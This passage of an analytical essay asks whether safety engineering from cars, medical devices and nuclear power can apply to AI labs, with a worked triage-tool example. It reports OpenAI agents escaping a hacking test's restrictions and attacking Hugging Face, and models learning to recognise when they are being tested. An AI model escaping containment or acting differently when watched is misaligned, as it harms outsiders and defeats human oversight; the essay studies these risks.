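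Anthropic's behavior is some evidence that competition makes the difference. Weeks after California's SB 53 increased its legal duties, Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause, citing careless rivals. It kept a narrower promise that applies only when it has a clear lead, as a company would if its rivals were the main obstacle. But companies have an obvious reason to blame competitors for unpopular decisions, and Anthropic has not yet had to act on the remaining promise.

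The effect of culture is easiest to see in whether people take easy precautions, as Uber's unwatched recordings suggest. When OpenAI's on-call staff let the hacking test continue after the alarm in June 2026, a short pause would have been only a small setback for the company. Competition could still have contributed indirectly if it had left the team overworked or understaffed.

A comparison within OpenAI is more revealing, because everyone involved faced the same law and competition. Its staff told JFrog about the software flaw within a day, but told no outsider that agents had escaped their restrictions. Only the flaw fell under an established custom of disclosure, so the difference fits the cultural explanation well. Embarrassment may also explain it, since the flaw was in another company's product. If OpenAI's promised framework for disclosing such incidents leads staff to report their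 own agents' escapes just as quickly, that would be some evidence that the lack of a custom mattered more than embarrassment.

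## Could a general-purpose model be engineered like a car or a medical device?

Quickly disclosing that a lab's agents have escaped helps other companies react, but it doesn't prevent the escape. Makers of cars and medical devices try to rule out the worst failures before anyone uses the product. Several critics want AI labs to do the same. Others doubt that anyone could engineer a general-purpose model this way, or think delaying its release would do more harm than good.

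### The case for borrowing

David Robinson gave the best-known version of the argument when he resigned from OpenAI. "The time for trial and error is over," he wrote (Reuters, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*, 2026). He argued that a company that looks for problems by releasing products is bound to have occasional failures, and that "the scale of those failures is growing as systems get more capable" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026).

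It is hard to dispute that failures will recur. If each launch had only a 10% chance of a serious failure, the 12 launches whose safety reports Robinson supervised would have had a 72% chance of at least one (1 − 0.9¹²). But the industries he admires also learned from failures. Kroll and colleagues repeat an aviation saying that checklists are "written in blood". So Robinson's conclusion depends on his claim about scale, because trial and error does not work if a single failure could be too large to recover from.

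According to 华尔街见闻, Robinson supported that claim by citing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had joined the board of OpenAI's foundation a few weeks earlier. Christiano had warned that AI's rapid acceleration carried a real risk of a catastrophic, irreversible loss of control in the very near future.

Robinson proposed that labs draw on the experience of industries such as nuclear power, where layers of backup prevent one person's mistake from causing a meltdown. Robinson also proposed that labs develop a new science for making sure that models choose safely when nobody is watching, and that they do so before building much more capable systems. In calling for a new science, Robinson in effect concedes that labs can't simply copy existing engineering.

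In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare AI with three kinds of project that engineers find unusually hard. Engineers can't retrieve a space probe to repair it, a nuclear reactor can run out of control faster than its operators can respond, and a secure computer system must withstand attackers who look for cases its designers missed. Yudkowsky and Soares think that building an AI much smarter than people combines all three difficulties, and that AI developers understand their product far less well than reactor engineers do. They want governments to stop attempts to build one, because they don't believe better engineering habits would be enough.

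Kroll and colleagues agree that labs are ignoring other industries' lessons, but they reject the focus on hypothetical future catastrophes and the claim that AI is so new that it needs its own theory of safety. Many of the hazards they describe come from how organisations treat warnings and deadlines. At Chernobyl, operators postponed a safety test for hours so that nearby factories could meet their quotas, which left the test to a night shift that did not recognise the danger. At Silicon Valley Bank, an internal test showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank, so its risk staff changed the model's assumptions about two and a half years before the bank collapsed.

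These lessons are the easiest to transfer, because a lab doesn't need to understand neural networks to let a worried engineer stop a test. It does have to give the engineer real authority. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had little effect when colleagues knew the disagreement was only a role.

In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) applied Leveson's ideas to the first International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts had just published. Dobbe objected that the experts defined an AI system as models plus other software, such as filters, and left out the people who use it, so they tended to confuse safety with the reliability of a model's answers. But a safe system can contain unreliable parts. For example, airlines can use imperfect weather forecasts because pilots receive new measurements and know how to respond to sudden changes.

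If safety depends on the whole arrangement, nobody can establish it by testing or filtering the model alone. Dobbe concluded that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron and recommended simpler, specialised systems for many safety-critical jobs. Khlaaf similarly doubted that any model could be called safe in general. Still, a lab can make a model less dangerous in almost every setting, for example by training it not to explain how to make a nerve agent.

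### What high-reliability engineering requires

Joshua Achiam, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in 2021 that people worried about AI catastrophes were making a very dumb mistake by rejecting the safety practices of other professions. He wanted AI developers to write hundreds of pages specifying how a system should behave in each use and how much error is acceptable. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, replied in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* He had spent about six years at an engineering firm where colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and an instrument for a probe that flew through the Sun's outer atmosphere.

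As Byrnes describes it, those engineers began by establishing exactly what a device had to do and in which conditions. They used the properties of its parts to predict how the whole device should perform. Then they shook, heated and irradiated it, and compared detailed measurements with their predictions. Even if a device survived a vibration test, an unexpected measurement worried them because it meant they had misunderstood something. An AI lab can usually see whether a model passed a test, but it has no comparable theory of the model's behaviour to check the result against.

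Byrnes thinks the method would not work for an AI that could found and run a company by itself. When Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have specified how to run its cloud computing business, because that kind of business did not yet exist. An AI that did similar work would be valuable because it handled situations nobody had foreseen.

Yet Byrnes thinks such an AI would need this kind of engineering more than any earlier product. Once many copies could act around the world and gain lasting power, they would have to behave well the first time. He suspects a useful specification would describe the AI's motives rather than its actions, but admits he doesn't know how to write or test one.

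In the comments on his post, one reader pointed out that labs already write long specifications for chatbots, on topics such as medical advice and weapons. Another suggested that the many AIs in a data centre could check one another, much as engineers build reliable systems from unreliable parts. A third, who had worked on large cloud services, noted that each improvement beyond about 99.9% reliability costs far more than the last and makes it harder to add features.

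Byrnes responded to proposals for making AI reliable at narrow tasks by noting that a car can work 99.99% of the time on a warm, dry track and still fail in cold rain. This comparison is a good reason not to treat success with today's chatbots as proof that more independent systems will also succeed. It is a weaker objection to using engineering methods on the products labs sell now.

Methods like these also depend on an organisation that keeps following them when nothing has gone wrong for years. Researchers call groups that manage this, such as aircraft carrier crews, "high-reliability organisations". According to Kroll and colleagues, these organisations investigate small irregularities and value maintenance as well as invention.

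In *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard*, a 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong, Raymond Arnold considered whether an AI lab could become a high-reliability organization. He found few convincing examples outside nuclear power and aviation. Hospitals started copying those industries in the 2000s and took years to reduce their errors, even though everyone there can see when a patient dies and wants to prevent it. A lab often gets much less clear feedback, so it would probably have to start changing its habits years before it built a system that required the new ones.

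### Can labs work around what they don't know?

Engineers can specify what must not happen, even if nobody can specify everything a general-purpose model should do. Leveson's STPA method does this by identifying unacceptable losses and the system states that could lead to them. Byrnes replies that nobody knows how to make an AI dependably obey even a short rule such as "don't break the law". A capable AI could find loopholes in a long list of prohibitions, and telling it to follow their spirit amounts to telling it not to do bad things.

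He is right about rules that the AI has to interpret, but many useful requirements concern the equipment around it. For example, engineers could have checked the routes out of OpenAI's hacking test without knowing the agents' goals or how they should have solved the test.

The lack of a fixed setting is a commercial problem as much as a technical one. Waymo limits its cars to places it has prepared for, and a lab could release a model for a few uses and add others as it gathers evidence. The lab would lose sales, since customers pay for generality, and some customers would try to use the model for other things anyway. However, labs already restrict access to their most powerful hacking tools, so they can take this approach when they consider the danger serious enough.

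Carmakers design a brake to do a particular job, whereas labs discover many of a model's abilities after training it. Medicines are a better comparison, because chemists often cannot predict what a new drug will do in the body. Companies test a drug on a small group of people, then on larger groups of patients, and regulators or ethics committees can stop the trials. This is trial and error in which the company doesn't control every step. Such testing wouldn't be enough for an AI agent that can escape from the trial and harm outsiders, so a lab would also have to contain the agent.

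A product that detects when it is being tested is harder to deal with, and carmakers have built such products too. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect an official emissions test and pollute less until it was over. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on ordinary roads and found nitrogen oxide emissions up to 35 times the legal limit. The European Union later added road tests to its approval process.

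AI models can learn to recognise tests without anyone programming them to. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues asked models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92. Robinson also doubted that existing tests reveal what a model really intends.

Labs can partly copy the road tests by running a model on realistic versions of past work. But they can't safely give a model a real chance to seize control of important systems, which is when honest behaviour would matter most.

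### The defence of iterative deployment

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) is OpenAI's best defence of releasing models and then correcting them. A small number of employees had been using a model designed to work by itself for long periods, and it misbehaved in ways that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added a monitor that examined whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. It concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior."

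The argument for this limited release is much stronger than the one for releasing a new chatbot to hundreds of millions of people, because few people were exposed and OpenAI could withdraw the model at once. Careful engineers in any industry would want to see how a product behaves in limited use, and forbidding this would leave only tests that are certain to miss something.

OpenAI published its defence of iterative deployment on 20 July 2026, a day before it announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A slow release can't protect outsiders from a model that does damage during testing, so iterative deployment needs reliable containment from the start.

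People also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Fortune (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, criticised an earlier account of the company's approach. He thought it encouraged OpenAI to release a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. By contrast, the maker of a high-risk medical device has to show that the device is safe enough, and uncertainty counts against the maker.

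OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, which Brundage criticised, does allow exceptions. If a model's risks became unacceptable, OpenAI might test it only in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release the model's inventions but not the model itself. OpenAI also credited the idea of using several layers of protection to fields such as aerospace and nuclear power.

Waiting may also do harm, by keeping a useful medical tool from patients or letting a less careful competitor get ahead. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considers defence the best reason to keep training smarter models quickly. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that society will need powerful AI to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents, but that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness". His argument supports building such models and giving them to defenders early, as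 OpenAI did with Astra, more strongly than it supports releasing them quickly to everyone.

### Two rules for parts built for no particular product

Carmakers and device makers often buy components that the supplier did not design for their particular product, and their standards have rules for this. For example, a chipmaker may not know whether its chip will control a car's brakes or its wipers, so ISO 26262 lets the chipmaker develop it as a "safety element out of context".

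The chipmaker assumes a use, such as a braking system that needs level D, and writes down the safety requirements that would follow. It also records what it expects from the rest of the car, for example that a backup will take over within 10 milliseconds of an error signal. It designs and tests the chip to meet those requirements and gives the carmaker the list of assumptions. The carmaker must check each assumption. If the backup takes 50 milliseconds, the carmaker must change the car or the chip, or show that the difference is harmless.

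IEC 62304 covers components that may come with much less evidence. Its category "software of unknown provenance" includes generally available software not developed for medical devices, and older software without adequate development records. A commercial language model fits this category well. The device maker must state what it needs the component to do, record the exact version, and review any published list of known faults. For software that could injure someone, the maker must also analyse how a failure or unexpected result from the component could contribute to harm.

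### A language model in a triage tool

Suppose a company builds a triage tool for a clinic's website. Patients type in their symptoms, an AI lab's model reads them, and the tool tells each patient to call an ambulance, see a doctor that day, book an ordinary appointment or treat the problem at home. If it told someone having a heart attack to stay at home, the patient could die, so the software starts in class C.

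Under the car industry's rule, the lab would first write down its assumptions. It might assume that patients are adults who write in English and describe their own symptoms, and that a nurse reviews every decision to keep someone at home. The company could enforce the language requirement and provide the nurse, but it couldn't be sure that patients were describing themselves accurately.

Labs already state some conditions like these. In October 2025, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited tailored medical advice unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. But a chipmaker also supplies evidence that its chip will work if the carmaker meets the conditions, and a usage policy contains no such evidence.

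The lab could not show that it developed the model to the required level, because nobody can trace the requirement "recognise a heart attack" to particular parts of a neural network. This route is also meant for components developed under ISO 26262's own procedures, which labs don't follow. The list of assumptions would still be useful to customers, even though it could not qualify the model for level D.

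The medical rule goes further because it doesn't require the component to have a good history:

| Step | What the company can do | Where it runs into trouble |
|---|---|---|
| State what the model must do | Require "ambulance" for a defined list of warning signs | Patients describe the same symptom in countless ways |
| Record the version | Choose a dated version of the model | The lab may retire it before the company can validate a replacement |
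| Review known faults | Read the system card and search for reported problems | System cards are not complete fault lists |
| Analyse possible failures | Trace wrong, late, missing and inconsistent answers to their effects on patients | It cannot inspect the model to find out what triggers them |
| Manage updates | Repeat its tests on each new version | An update meant to improve one kind of answer may change others |

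The company can make up for some of these gaps by limiting what the model can do. It could restrict the model to the four permitted answers and deny it access to other systems. It could also add a separate checklist, used with every patient, that covers chest pain, breathing and other warning signs, and let the model raise the urgency but never lower it. ENSEMBLE's engineers similarly limited their platooning software.

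Suppose 100,000 patients use the tool in a year and 1,000 of them need an ambulance. If the model misses 2% of those emergencies, it misses 20 patients. Adding a checklist that independently misses 10% of emergencies would reduce this to two.

However, some people have heart attacks without typical chest pain, and both the model and the checklist may miss them. If half of the model's 20 misses are such patients and the checklist catches none of them, the tool will miss those ten and probably one of the others. The checklist would then prevent nine failures instead of 18. The company should therefore look specifically for patients whom both would miss, and perhaps have a nurse call anyone who describes their symptoms vaguely.

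The company could also test the most important claim directly. If the model missed none of about 3,000 representative emergencies, the company could be 95% confident, by the 3/n rule, that the model misses fewer than one in 1,000. A large group of hospitals could collect that many cases. The company would need fresh cases if it used the first set to improve the tool, and would have to repeat the test when the model changed.

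All of this works because the model can give only four answers. If the company let it discuss treatment freely, recommend doses and order medicines, it could fail in so many ways that the checklist would cover few of them. The component rules therefore support Dobbe's preference for narrow systems, although a company can make a narrow product from a general model by restricting its outputs.

They offer less help when people use a chatbot directly. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people asked ChatGPT about health and wellness each week. No separate device maker checks the model's assumptions for these users, so OpenAI would have to do that job as well as its own.

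Neither rule would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents escaped before anyone had built them into a product. For that kind of danger, an AI lab is more like a nuclear plant or a pathogen laboratory than a parts supplier. An outside authority could set conditions for the site, covering how the lab contains a model during training and testing and who can shut the model down.

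### Harms that engineering doesn't settle

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) warn against treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. They would count any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on privacy, bias and concentrated power as well as catastrophes. They want researchers to judge each effort by how much harm it could prevent, and to give people who study social harms a voice in political debates about AI safety.

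Kroll and colleagues give a medical example of why the boundary matters. An American healthcare algorithm used patients' past costs to estimate how ill they were. Black patients had lower costs than white patients with the same conditions, partly because of unequal access to care. The algorithm therefore underestimated Black patients' needs, and it would have treated them unfairly even if it had predicted costs perfectly.

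Safety engineers could have counted unequal care as a loss to prevent, and Dobbe notes that people have already used system safety methods to promote fairness and privacy. The methods are therefore broader than Harding and Kirk-Giannini's contrast might suggest. But somebody has to decide which harms count before an engineer can analyse them. Some harms, such as a company gaining too much political power through its models, could also get worse as the models became more dependable.
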